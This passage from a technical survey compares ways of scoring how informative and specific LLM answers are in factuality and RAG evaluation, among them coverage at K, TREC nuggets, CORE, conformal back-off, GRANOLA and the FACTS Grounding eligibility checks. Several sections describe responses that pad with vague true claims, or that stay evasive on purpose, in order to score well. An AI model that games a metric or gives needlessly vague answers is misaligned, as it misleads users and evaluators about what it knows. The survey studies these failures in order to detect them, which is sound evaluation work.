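Researchers also define K in different ways. For each subject area, Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims they extracted per response, across all models. *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of *supported* claims, which guarantees that at least half of the responses in an area get full coverage. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* describes K as the number of facts a user wants. A median depends on which models are compared, so adding a few terse ones could lower K and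 raise every model's coverage.

Jafari and colleagues call such targets "inherently brittle", because the right number of facts depends on the question and on how much detail the user asked for. A single K for a whole subject area can't vary with either. If K is 20, a complete answer to a question that needs three facts scores 0.15 for coverage, while one that gives 20 of 100 relevant facts scores 1.

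The F-score at K has a second weakness, which no choice of K can fix. It counts supported claims whether or not they matter, so a response can reach the target by getting longer without necessarily becoming more informative. Answer C has no coverage by the original definition, but at K = 5 it gets 0.2 for its one true claim. If it added four more vague but true claims, such as "Revenue was lower than before" and "The company operates at least one plant", it would tie with answer A at 1.

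### Lists compiled from other answers

An evaluator can avoid choosing K by compiling an approximate list of the facts that matter. *VeriFact*, another 2025 paper, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (unrelated to the clinical system of the same name), does this for the 1,096 questions in its benchmark, FACTRBench. For the 649 questions taken from real chatbot conversations, the researchers had four language models write answers and kept the facts that a web search supported. For the other 447, taken from moderated Reddit forums such as r/AskHistorians, they extracted facts from popular human answers.

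The choice of list had a large effect on coverage. GPT-4o covered 77% of the facts on the first set and 17% on the second, while its support precision fell only from 85% to 81%. GPT-4o was one of the four models that helped write the first list, which gave it an advantage. But Mistral 7B didn't help write either list, and its coverage also fell, from 52% to 13%. The researchers think the main reason is that people's answers are far more diverse than models' answers. The questions differ too, so 17% coverage doesn't necessarily mean that a response contained little information.

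One of their examples closely resembles answer C. Asked why English was not the official language of the United States, Llama 3.1 70B replied that it was the most common language but had no official status at the federal level. This answer scored 100% for support precision. Its coverage score of 34% is surprisingly high for an answer that gives no reason, probably because the list included background facts that counted as much as the reasons.

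### Nuggets

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), introduced a method in 2003 that deals with this problem by sorting facts by importance. An assessor reads the relevant documents, lists short facts called nuggets, and labels each one "vital" if a good answer must contain it or "okay" if it is merely worth having. The assessor then marks which nuggets each answer contains.

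Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe how TREC adapted the method for RAG systems. Each nugget gets one of three labels: support, partial support or no support. The main score is strict:

vital coverage = vital nuggets that the answer fully supports ÷ all vital nuggets

Partial support counts as zero. If "The plant closed for five weeks" were a vital nugget, an answer that said only "The plant closed for a time" would score zero for it.

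Writing the nuggets by hand took an assessor about two and a half hours per question, and correcting a draft by GPT-4o took about one hour. A language model can also both write the nuggets and mark the answers. Pradeep and colleagues compared the rankings from this fully automatic method with rankings based on corrected nuggets and human marking. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Agreement was high for rankings of whole systems (0.89) but averaged only 0.49 for rankings of answers to a single question. That average rose to 0.66 when people corrected the nuggets and the model did only the marking. The automatic method is therefore better suited to choosing between systems than to judging one answer.

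Much of the disagreement between people and GPT-4o was about how specific a mention has to be. On the same nuggets, people gave the "partial support" label in 6.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 18.7%. People gave full support in 35.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 27.2%.

The following year's results show the opposite. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) compare scores from people and GPT-4.1, who graded the same 20 systems against the same nuggets. GPT-4.1 gave every system a higher vital coverage score than people did, with 0.48 against 0.39 for the best system. Coverage scores from different graders are therefore hard to compare, even when the graders use the same nuggets.

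The 2025 systems answered each two- or three-sentence request in at most 400 words and cited a passage for each sentence of the answer. NIST's assessors graded coverage on 22 requests, and on 17 they checked whether the cited passages supported the sentences. The table shows five systems under the names their developers gave them. In the last column, a partly supported sentence gets half credit.

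| System | Vital coverage | Support for sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| IDACCS-nugg-gpt-4-1 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| e5_monot5_searchR1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| no-llm-refined | 0.06 | 0.84 |

The system no-llm-refined had the best support of the 20 but the lowest coverage, while Kun-Third had the best coverage but weak support. This reversal is starker than the one in the Formula 1 study, and here people did the grading. However, e5_monot5_searchR1 did badly on both measures, so this isn't a simple trade-off. The figures don't show whether no-llm-refined's sentences were vague or off the subject. Kun-Third's low support doesn't mean that it invented most of its content, because assessors checked only the first passage cited for each sentence, and a true sentence with the wrong citation failed.

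Nuggets can be vague themselves. For a request about sport and society, one vital nugget was "Athlete compensation is highly unequal and controversial", which a response can cover with a general remark and no figures. A second measure is even easier to score well on, because it counts a subtopic as covered if the answer fully supports just one of its nuggets. Kun-Third scores 0.70 on it.

Limiting the length of the list introduces another error. The 2024 procedure allowed at most 30 nuggets per question and kept the top 20, which sometimes removed vital ones. Including or omitting a removed fact then has no effect on an answer's score. *RAVine* (2025), a benchmark for search systems, raised the limit to 60 after finding that 95% of questions had about 56 vital nuggets or fewer.

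### Weighting facts by importance

Jafari and colleagues replace the two categories with a scale. They extract facts from retrieved documents, and a language model rates each from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and again for its importance to the topic. They rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combine them into a weight:

weighted coverage = total weight of the covered facts ÷ total weight of all facts

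Suppose the plant closure and the lapsed contract each have a weight of 1, the cost of each has a weight of 0.75, and the length of the closure has a weight of 0.25. Answer B gets only the length wrong, so its coverage rises from 0.8 to 0.93. An answer that named the two causes without any figures would get 0.53 instead of 0.4. Weighting lowers the penalty for errors on minor facts, but it also raises the score of an answer that gives only the main points.

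The researchers tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on biographies and two sets of general questions. The models covered a few highly important facts better than the full list. Longer answers weren't always more complete. On one set, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every fact on the list and GPT-4o mini made about five, but they covered nearly the same share of the facts (44% and 43%). Support precision was 29% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 39% for GPT-4o mini.

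The scores on biographies were much lower and probably reflect the retrieved documents more than the models. The documents supported only 9.9% of Mistral 7B's claims, whereas Jiang and colleagues, using FActScore, measured 54.0% for a Mistral 7B model. If the documents lacked that much of what the models wrote, the list of facts drawn from them was probably incomplete too.

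## Measuring how specific a statement is

An evaluator without a usable list of needed facts can instead grade how much detail each statement gives, most simply by counting details. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) includes a judge prompt that equates specificity with names, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, dates and durations, with higher scores for texts that contain more of them. Answer A would score well and answer C badly, but answer B would tie with A because "six weeks" is also a duration. An answer that listed the founders' names and birthdays might score higher than A and B.

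*SCORE* (2026), a framework for grading answers about hazards, checks details chosen to suit the subject against retrieved text. Judge models label each claim "yes", "no" or "n/a" for four details (the type of hazard, its location, its timing and its intensity), and the score is a weighted average of the results. For the revenue question, the four details might be cause, place, duration and cost, and Answer B would then lose credit on duration. Someone has to choose the details for each subject in advance, which is a drawback.

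An evaluator should check that any measure of specificity does better than a word count. *PROMPT2BOX* (2026), which estimates how specific users' prompts are, compares its results with prompt length because earlier researchers had found length to be a strong predictor. If a specificity score for responses mostly tracked length, it would reward padding.

### How unlikely a claim is

Jiang and colleagues designed CORE to stop uninformative biographies like the ones they generated from scoring well. CORE weights each claim by how unlikely it would seem to someone who knows only trivial things about the topic:

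weight(claim) = −log P(claim | trivial claims)

For biographies, the trivial claims include "X is a person", "X breathes" and "X is famous". The weight is Carnap and Bar-Hillel's logarithmic measure, calculated for a reader who already knows the trivial claims. To estimate the probability, the researchers trained an entailment model to output a number between 0 and 1 instead of a label. They run the model once for each trivial claim and keep the lowest weight.

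CORE then picks the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim entails another. A checker verifies only those claims, and the score is the share it finds supported. For example, an extractor might turn one sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into four claims, from "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969" down to "Michael Collins was a pilot". Each claim entails the next, so CORE can keep only one, and it keeps the most specific one, which has the highest weight.

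The weights also penalize a response that covers every possibility. Suppose a response states that a coin landed both heads and tails. If an ordinary scorer checks "heads" and "tails" separately, it finds one of them true and gives the response 50%. CORE keeps the combined claim because its probability is lower than the product of the separate probabilities, so the response gets 0.

The table shows how CORE changed FActScore results for biographies.

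| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Normal biographies lost only a few points, while the uninformative ones lost enough to score below them. With CORE, the half-falsified biographies never scored higher than the originals, no matter how many empty sentences the researchers added. CORE was less effective on geography, where Mistral's uninformative answers still scored 53.7%, compared with 78.3% for its normal ones.

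CORE uses the weights to choose claims but not to calculate the final share, so a chosen claim worth 0.1 bits counts as much as one worth 10. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the basic method keeps even an uninformative claim if it doesn't overlap with another, so they add a step that removes claims entailed by a list of trivial ones. That step would not remove Answer C unless the list included something like "The company faced difficulties". Without such an entry, Answer C would still score 1, because its only claim is supported.

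An evaluator could penalise answer C by adding up the weights of the supported claims, but odd details can easily inflate this total. If the company report mentioned that a peacock lived in the Ohio plant's car park, a sentence about the peacock would be true and very improbable, so it might add more bits than "A plant closure reduced revenue". To guard against this, CORE can multiply each weight by 1 if the claim is judged relevant and by 0 if it is not.

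Rare words are harder to deal with. The probability a model assigns to a sentence depends on its exact wording, so "The Ohio manufactory closed for thirty-five days" might score higher than the same fact in plain words. Facts the model has memorized can also distort the estimate. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) used the same measure, but first replaced people's names with "PersonX" so that memorized facts about them would not affect the result.

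### Entailment in the other direction

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, represent each output as the set of all statements that entail it. For "Abraham Lincoln was born in Kentucky", the set includes "Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky" and every other statement that places his birth in the state. The output is correct if the set contains the true answer. A vaguer output has a larger set, which is more likely to contain the true answer.

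An ordinary entailment check tests only whether the truth is in the set. To find out whether the set is needlessly large, an evaluator can also run the check in reverse, testing whether the response entails a specific answer. Coverage checks run in the same direction, but this check needs only one reference answer per question. In the table, the reference answer is "The Ohio plant closed for five weeks".

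| Response | Does the source entail the response? | Does the response entail the reference? |
|---|---|---|
| "The Ohio plant closed for five weeks, costing $9 million." | yes | yes |
| "The Ohio plant closed for more than a month." | yes | no |
| "Something at the company changed." | yes | no |
| "The Ohio plant closed for six weeks." | no | no |

The reverse check separates the first response from the vaguer ones, but it is pass/fail, so "more than a month" gets the same score as "something changed". A short reply such as "Five weeks" also fails unless the evaluator first combines it with the question to make a full sentence.

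The classifiers also introduce errors. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme needed to group sampled answers that meant the same thing. The usual method is to test whether two answers entail each other, but they found the resulting groups noisy and too sensitive to wording, so they had a language model group the answers instead.

### What a reader could answer

A response that contains little information leaves its reader unable to answer questions about the source. An evaluator can measure this by having one model write questions from the source and a second model answer them using only the response. The score is the share of questions the second model answers correctly, minus the share it answers correctly without the response. The subtraction is needed because a guess at a question like "Did a plant close?" is right half the time, and the model's training data may contain the answers to others.

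Suppose we ask five questions about the company report: which plant closed, how long it was closed, what the closure cost, what else reduced revenue, and what that cost. A reader who has only answer A can answer all five. A reader who has only B would get four right and one wrong, and a reader who has only C or D couldn't answer any.

The result depends on the questions. A model asked to write questions may favour facts that are easy to ask about, such as dates, over more important ones. As with coverage, copying the whole source would get a full score.

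Qi, Zhang and Manning (2020), in *Stay Hungry, Stay Focused*, used question answering in a related way, to grade the questions in a conversation. A student asks a teacher about a topic, and only the teacher has the text with the answers. The researchers gave each of the student's questions to a question-answering model that could see the text, and measured how much of its answer was new:

informativeness = 1 − the largest share of the answer's words found in any one earlier answer

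If the teacher has already answered "The Ohio plant closed for five weeks", a question answered with "The Ohio plant closed" scores 0, and one answered with "Retail contract lapsed" scores 1. Questions that the model classifies as unanswerable also score 0.

Qi and colleagues acknowledge that vague questions can score undeservedly well on this measure, since "What else?" nearly always brings out something new. The people who wrote the conversations in their dataset used such questions too. The measure also fails when the question-answering model doesn't detect that a question is unanswerable. In one conversation about the singer Alison Moyet's career in the 1990s, the model gave high scores to questions about her first album, which the text was unlikely to cover.

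### Picking out the right source

To deal with generic questions such as "What else?", Qi and colleagues added a specificity score. They trained a classifier to distinguish the real next question in a conversation from questions that occurred more than once in the training data and from questions elsewhere in the same conversation. A question's specificity is the probability the classifier gives to its being the real next question. A question that would fit almost any conversation should score low.

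They then used reinforcement learning to train a question-writing model on the two scores, weighted equally. The table shows the average scores on test conversations.

| Questions | Informativeness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.635 | 0.821 |
| Model before this training | 0.664 | 0.779 |
| Model after this training | 0.752 | 0.835 |

By these scores, the trained model asked better questions than people did. But two doctoral students who compared the questions without knowing who wrote them found the human question more specific in about 56% of comparisons and the model's in only 15%. Qi and colleagues say people thought less of the model's questions overall largely because they were too generic, which the specificity score was supposed to prevent. Training helped somewhat, since the students rated the trained model's questions more specific than the untrained model's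 in 25.5% of comparisons and less specific in 18%.

An evaluator can apply the same idea to responses by testing whether a response picks out its source among similar ones. The inputs are the response, its source and a collection of comparable documents. If a checker finds that k of the n documents support the response, then:

discrimination = log₂(n ÷ k) bits

Suppose the collection holds 64 quarterly reports from companies whose revenue fell. The counts below are invented.

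| Statement | Reports that support it | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| "The company faced challenges that reduced its revenue." | 64 | 0 bits |
| "A plant closed." | 8 | 3 bits |
| "The Ohio plant closed for five weeks." | 1 | 6 bits |

This method quantifies the complaint that an answer could fit any company. It also estimates how improbable a statement is by counting real documents, so unusual wording should matter less, provided the checker understands the wording.

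The choice of comparison documents has a large effect. Almost any mention of a factory would stand out among reports on unrelated industries, but only the dates and figures might stand out among the same company's reports for other quarters. A name can also identify the source without telling the reader anything. "Acme faced challenges" would identify Acme's report among all 64, so the evaluator should remove names that the question already gives.

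Errors by the checker add up across a large collection. Two of the models that Hobbs and Hinson tested wrongly accepted a third of unsupported claims. At that rate, about 22 of the 64 reports would seem to support the statement about Ohio, and its score would fall from 6 bits to about 1.5. Claims about the wrong company should be easier to reject than the claims in that test, so the real loss would probably be smaller. Checking whether the true source gets the highest support score is less sensitive to such errors than counting how many reports the checker accepts.

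### Answers at several levels of detail

Where a question has one short answer, an evaluator can list correct versions of it from the most to the least specific. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, call this approach GRANOLA. An answer is accurate if it matches any entry on the list. Its informativeness depends on the position i of the most specific entry that it matches:

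informativeness = e^(−λ(i − 1))

The number λ sets how quickly credit falls. With λ at 0.5, answers to "When was Barack Obama born?" might score as follows.

| Answer | Position | Accuracy | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "August 4, 1961" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "1961" | 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
| "The early 1960s" | 3 | 1 | 0.37 |
| "The 20th century" | 4 | 1 | 0.22 |
| "1962" | none | 0 | 0 |

To build a test set, the researchers took 12,452 questions about people, places and works, looked up short descriptions in Wikidata and had a language model write the vaguer answers. They checked the answers to 124 questions by hand and found no false ones. About 6% of the cases had an answer that was too obvious to be useful, such as "a music label" for the label that represents a singer. Another 9% had answers in the wrong order.

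An answer's position in its list is only a rough guide to how specific it is. The list for one birthplace runs from "Westcliff-on-Sea" to "Essex" to "England", and the list for August von Hayek's child runs from "Friedrich Hayek" to "an economist". "Essex" and "an economist" get the same score because both come second, although "Essex" narrows the possibilities far more. An evaluator could fix this by using one of the measures in bits instead of position.

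Similarity to the most specific answer is not a good substitute for the list. BLEURT, a model that scores how close two texts are in meaning, gave vaguer correct answers an average score of 0.28 and wrong answers 0.26.

Yona and colleagues also proposed a method, DRAG, for choosing how detailed an answer should be. It samples several answers from a model and responds with what they have in common. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for an economist's date of birth, its answers included March 22, May 19 and August 15, 1958. All three dates were wrong, but the year was right, so DRAG should answer "1958". If the samples have nothing meaningful in common, it abstains.

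The next table compares methods for one Google model, PaLM 2-M. The last column is 100% minus the others, so it is approximate.

| Method | Wrong | Abstained | Correct but vaguer | Correct in full detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no abstaining | 50% | 0% | 5% | 45% |
| Model may say "I don't know" | 35–37% | 20% | 5% | 38–40% |
| DRAG | 35–37% | 7% | 20% | 36–38% |

DRAG cut errors by about 14 points, but it also cut fully detailed answers by about 8 points. Allowing the model to abstain reduced both by nearly the same amounts, but left far more questions without any answer. Yona and colleagues point out that some of DRAG's gain may come from guessing. A model that knows nothing about a person with a Russian-sounding name can still guess "Russia" as the place of birth, and will be right more often than if it guesses a city.

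### Backing off until an error target holds

DRAG reduces errors but doesn't promise any particular error rate. Conformal methods do, by using examples with known answers to decide how far a model should back off. Mohri and Hashimoto's version removes doubtful claims from a long answer:

1. GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into claims.
2. It writes five more answers to the same question. Each claim gets a confidence score equal to the number of these answers that contain it.
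3. For each question in a calibration set, people check the claims. The researchers find the lowest confidence threshold at which, there and at every higher threshold, all the remaining claims are correct.
4. They sort these thresholds and pick one high enough for the target. With 25 calibration questions and a target of 80%, it is the 21st lowest, because (25 + 1) × 0.8 = 20.8, rounded up.
5. For new questions, the system removes every claim below that threshold and merges the rest.

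If the new questions resemble the calibration questions, an output has at least an 80% chance of containing no false claims, averaged over many calibration sets. With sets this small, the measured accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across sets.

They tested the method on 50 questions from each of three datasets.

| Task | Outputs with no false claim | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|
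| Biographies | from about 25% to about 80% | about half |
| Questions typed into Google | up about 15 points | about a quarter |
| Maths problems | up about 15 points | about a tenth |

Most biographies lost around half their claims, so the method did not just delete a few hard ones. The filtered biography of Zamfir Ralli-Arbore kept his years of birth and death and its description of him as a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia, but lost his party and his work as a historian.

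The guarantee also holds when the filter removes everything from an output. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) notes that the usual measure counts an empty output as factual, which can inflate results when the filter is strict. The paper proposes measuring factuality only over non-empty outputs. On its own, this would have the same flaw as leaving abstentions out of an average, so the paper also includes a measure that rewards non-empty outputs.

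Removing claims doesn't help with a question that needs a single fact, because removing the only claim amounts to abstaining. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme replace the claim with a less specific one. They sample 100 answers from Llama 3 8B and group those that mean the same. Starting with the most common group, they add other groups, nearest in meaning first, and have GPT-4o write a claim that fits the included answers but not the excluded ones. For the largest city in the United States, the samples might include New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. If the set includes New York and Los Angeles but not Chicago, the claim becomes "a coastal city". A calibration step sets how many of the samples the claim must cover to reach the accuracy target.

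On SimpleQA, a set of short questions that its makers chose to be hard for GPT-4, the small Llama model beat GPT-4o's accuracy of 38.2% by giving less specific answers. It also did much better this way than when it was given the option to abstain. On both SimpleQA and a set of real Google queries, accuracy rose as the answers got vaguer, while the average improbability of the claims fell steadily. In one example, the model was asked for the birthplace of the singer Pepi Litman. Its first answer, "Kiev", was wrong, and "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine" was also wrong, but dropping "central or eastern" made the answer correct.

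The comparison with GPT-4o needs care because its 38.2% comes from the benchmark's original grading, whereas Jiang, Liu and Van Durme changed the grading prompt to stop penalising general answers. Their version accepts "Somebody wrote it" as an answer to who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. A model that always gave such answers could get a near-perfect score, so the accuracy figures mean little without the improbability scores.

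The vague claims don't always match the answers they are supposed to cover. One of the researchers checked 53 of the claims by hand and found that they matched the sampled answers with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.91.

### Telling back-off from evasion

These methods treat vagueness as a reasonable response to uncertainty, but the same vague answer can be evasive when the model could have given more detail.

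A fair test is whether a more specific statement would also have met the accuracy target. Suppose a model answers the question about the closure 20 times, with 12 answers of "five weeks", seven of "six weeks" and one of "two months". If the shares reflect its chances of being right, the options are:

| Statement | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| "Five weeks" | 60% |
| "Five or six weeks" | 95% |
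| "More than a month" | 100% |
| "For a time" | 100% |

If a user wants answers that are at least 90% reliable, the model should say "five or six weeks". "Five weeks" is too specific to meet that standard, and "for a time" is vaguer than necessary. If the user is content with 50%, the model should say "five weeks". When the source gives the figure clearly, a capable model's answers should nearly all agree, so there is little reason to give a vaguer one. A vaguer answer is easier to justify when the source is vague or two passages conflict.

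The target has to allow for some errors, because as it approaches 100%, the most specific statement that meets it approaches a tautology. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme trained a model to rewrite claims at different levels of confidence, and some of its most cautious rewrites show this. When asked to weaken "Carl Rackemann played 10 One-Day Internationals" (a type of cricket match) until it was confident, the model wrote that the number was a positive integer. It weakened one birthday to "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". It kept the exact day for the founding of the United States at every level of confidence, as it should.

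Some of its rewrites were no longer about the subject. "Tadashi Imai died in 1999" first became a statement that he died "sometime between the 1960s and 2000", and then a statement that the date was uncertain or not specifically known. The last version turns the model's own doubt into a claim about what anyone knows, which may be false.

Yona and colleagues' rule for spotting obvious answers gives a minimum standard for back-off. An answer fails if someone could have given it without seeing the name in the question. "Earth" fails for "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" because it is true of anyone, while "England" passes. Answer C also fails, because someone who knew only that some company's revenue fell could have written it.

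Sampling can miss evasion in a model that has learned to be vague, because all 20 of its answers may be "for a time". The evaluator should also ask for the exact figure. If the model then answers "five weeks", it could have given that figure in its first answer.

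## Checks that reject responses which do not answer

An eligibility check is a separate yes-or-no judgement of whether a response answers the request at all. It needs no list of facts, reference answer or comparison documents. A response passes overall only if it answers the request and the source supports it.

### The gate in FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding has the best-documented check for rejecting responses that do not answer. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) announced the benchmark, which has 1,719 requests, each with a document and an instruction to use only that document. People wrote each request so that it could be answered from its document.

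Jacovi and colleagues give three examples of responses that are grounded but empty. In the first, a user asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy in a research report and is told that wind energy is good because it's renewable and clean, "but it has some challenges too". In the second, a user asks what caused the Great Depression and is told that it was a difficult time with many causes and effects. The third, about a company whose revenue fell, is nearly identical to answer C.

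The three models that judge grounding (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) also judge eligibility, using a different prompt. Each judge lists the instructions in the request, including implied ones, and ranks them by importance. It then checks the response and a baseline response against each instruction, and gives a verdict of "No Issues", "Minor Issue(s)" or "Major Issue(s)". A response is ineligible only if all three judges find major issues. An ineligible response counts as inaccurate even if it is perfectly grounded.

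A response fails the eligibility check only if all three judges reject it. This makes the check much more lenient than the grounding check, which averages the three judges' scores, so a single objection lowers the result. Jacovi and colleagues chose the eligibility rule to remove the worst responses while keeping the benchmark focused on grounding.

The table shows average scores for six of the nine models they tested.

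| Model | Grounding only | With the eligibility check | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8 | 82.9 | −2.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6 | 83.6 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.7 | 80.0 | −2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2 | 79.4 | −2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 78.8 | −1.0 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 62.1 | 61.7 | −0.4 |

Jacovi and colleagues describe the reduction as 1% to 5%, but the nine models' averages fell by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash dropped from first place to second, but the top two models' scores were close both before and after the reduction, and each score has an uncertainty of nearly 2 points.

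Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost about 1 point on the public half of the requests under every judge. On the private half, it lost about 6 points under two judges and 1.2 under the third. The two halves are random samples, so one of these figures may be a mistake.

A disqualification lowers a score only if the grounding judges had passed the response. A fall of 2.9 points therefore corresponds to about 50 of the 1,719 responses, and a fall of 0.4 points to about seven. Either the models rarely gave empty answers, or the check missed most of them.

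### What the eligibility judges missed

Jacovi and colleagues tested the judges on 450 responses that already had eligibility labels.

| Judge | Share of the positive class missed | Share of the negative class wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.7% | 16.3% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.0% | 12.3% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 80.7% | 5.3% | 69.6% |

The paper doesn't specify whether "positive" means eligible or ineligible. The rates imply 150 positive responses and 300 negative ones. "Ineligible" is the more likely meaning, because the alternative doesn't fit the leaderboard. If "positive" meant eligible, each judge would have rejected most of the eligible responses. All three would have agreed on rejecting at least 17% of them, and the leaderboard scores would have fallen by far more than 3 points.

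If "positive" means ineligible, Claude caught 56 of the 150 bad responses, Gemini caught 39 and GPT-4o caught 29. Because all three must agree, the combined check caught at most 29, or 19%. If the judges' errors were independent, it would have caught only about three. The true number is probably in between, since the judges are likely to notice the same blatant cases. A judge that passed every response would have been right 66.7% of the time, only slightly worse than these three.

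A stricter rule that disqualified a response after one objection would catch more of the bad responses, at least 56 of 150 (37%), but it would also wrongly reject at least 49 of the 300 good ones (16%). The unanimous rule wrongly rejects at most 16 good ones (5%). Even that rate could explain the whole fall in the leaderboard scores, so the scores don't show how often the models gave empty answers. The check may do better on answers as empty as the one about wind energy than on the average ineligible response.

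The judges also do not see the document. Jacovi and colleagues tested one prompt with only the user's request and another that added the document. With the document, the judges flagged fewer good responses but missed 74% to 92% of the responses they should have flagged, so the researchers chose the shorter prompt for all three judges.

A judge given only the request can detect that answer C gives no reason for the fall in revenue. It can't detect that "The Ohio plant closed" leaves out a second reason, except perhaps by comparison with the baseline response. It also can't verify whether "The report does not say why" is true.

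### The December 2025 version

*The FACTS Leaderboard* keeps the same requests and two checks, and its two newer judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5) also judge eligibility. The paper gives no error rates for the eligibility check, which was the weaker of the two in the first version, and doesn't restate the rule that all judges must agree to reject a response. If that rule still applies, two objections instead of three are now enough to reject a response, so equally strict judges would reject more responses.

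The new version also omits scores from before the eligibility check, so readers can no longer see the check's effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best final score, 74.2, compared with 83.6 for the top model in the first version. Newer models are unlikely to have become worse at this task, so the new judges are probably stricter. The scores don't show how much of the difference comes from each check.

### Screening out unclear responses

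People who check responses by hand sometimes use a different test. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) describes a protocol in which an annotator first reads the response and any earlier conversation, without seeing the source, and answers yes or no to whether the information is clear enough to understand and identify. The annotator sees the source only after answering "yes", and then judges whether it supports everything in the response.

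Rashkin and colleagues designed the first question to remove garbled sentences and ambiguous ones, such as those with unclear pronouns, because nobody can decide whether a source supports a statement without knowing what the statement means. "It closed for five weeks" fails if nothing earlier in the conversation shows what "it" is.

Answer C passes because its meaning is clear, even though it is unspecific. The protocol also doesn't test whether the response answers the user's question. A clear, well-supported sentence about the retail contract would pass even if the user had asked who runs the company.

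*Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023) combines two questions into one label: whether the answer can be interpreted and whether the passage supports it. Three raters judge each answer, and it counts as attributable if at least two find that the passage supports it. A rater who can't interpret the answer isn't asked about support, so an answer that two raters find unclear fails. An example that two raters flag as corrupted is removed from the data.

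### Detecting non-committal answers

Software for testing RAG systems often includes a relevance scorer, which grades how well a response fits the question. Ragas' official documentation page *Response Relevancy* describes a scorer that uses a language model to write three questions the response could be answering. The software converts these questions and the user's question into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning), measures how similar each generated question is to the user's, and averages the results.

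For example, if a user asks where France is and what its capital is, the response "France is in western Europe" leads only to questions about location. These don't match the full question well, so the response scores lower than one that also names Paris. In the documentation's example, a response with the date of the first Super Bowl scores 0.917. The metric doesn't check facts, so a wrong date would probably score about the same.

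On its own, this method would give high scores to some abstentions. "The report does not say why revenue fell" leads straight back to the question "Why did revenue fall?" The documentation doesn't mention a remedy, but the code contains one. *RAGASのプロンプトを理解する* (2025), a Japanese article that reproduces the relevant code, shows that the model also labels the response as committal or non-committal each time it writes a question. The prompt defines a non-committal answer as "evasive, vague, or ambiguous", with "I don't know" and "I'm not sure" as examples. The final score is then:

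relevancy = average similarity × 0 if every label is "non-committal", or × 1 otherwise

NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy*, the documentation of an independent version of the metric, describes the same rule.

As in FACTS Grounding, the verdict has to be unanimous, so a single "committal" label cancels the penalty. If the model labels an evasive answer correctly 80% of the time and its three labels are independent, the score drops to zero in only 51% of cases (0.8³). Labels from the same model usually agree more often than independent labels would, so the real rate should be closer to 80%.

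Answer E should score zero under this rule, but answer C might not, because the definition covers vague answers but both of its examples are admissions of ignorance. If C does not get the label, it could score higher than answer A. C mentions that revenue fell, so the model might well generate a question close to the user's. A lists a closure, a contract and two costs without mentioning revenue, so the model might generate questions about what the closure cost. This prediction is based on how the method works, and a developer could easily test it.

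A low relevancy score leads to rejection only if the developer sets up the check that way. A non-committal answer that scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for relevancy still averages 0.5. Taking the lower of the two scores, or setting a pass mark for each, would reject the answer.

Langfuse's *Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications* recommends a simpler method, in which a judge reads the question and the response and decides whether the response is relevant. Its prompt tells the judge to fail a response that covers only some parts of a multi-part question. Langfuse advises against combining relevance and faithfulness into one quality score, because developers need to know which one went wrong. A developer can still require a response to pass both checks and record each result separately.

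Relevance judges can also be too strict. Snowflake, a data company, reports 99% precision and 66% recall for its own judge on the HotpotQA question set. If the positive class is "relevant", as is usual, nearly everything the judge passed was relevant, but it rejected about a third of the relevant answers. Used to filter responses, it would have the opposite fault to the FACTS judges, which are too lenient.

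### The cost of rejecting every refusal

Under Langfuse's prompt, the judge must mark any refusal or "I don't know" as not relevant, "even if refusing was appropriate". Ragas does much the same, since the model that labels the response isn't given the source and so can't tell whether refusing was appropriate. The argument for this rule is that a model could otherwise become more and more cautious without changing its relevance score.

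Rejecting every response that does not answer does little harm in a benchmark like FACTS Grounding, where the document should always contain an answer. In benchmarks where the answer may be missing, this rule penalizes justified abstentions. In GaRAGe, a benchmark by Sorodoc and colleagues, annotators found too little information to answer 18% of the questions. A model that correctly declined those questions and answered the rest perfectly would score 82% under the rule.

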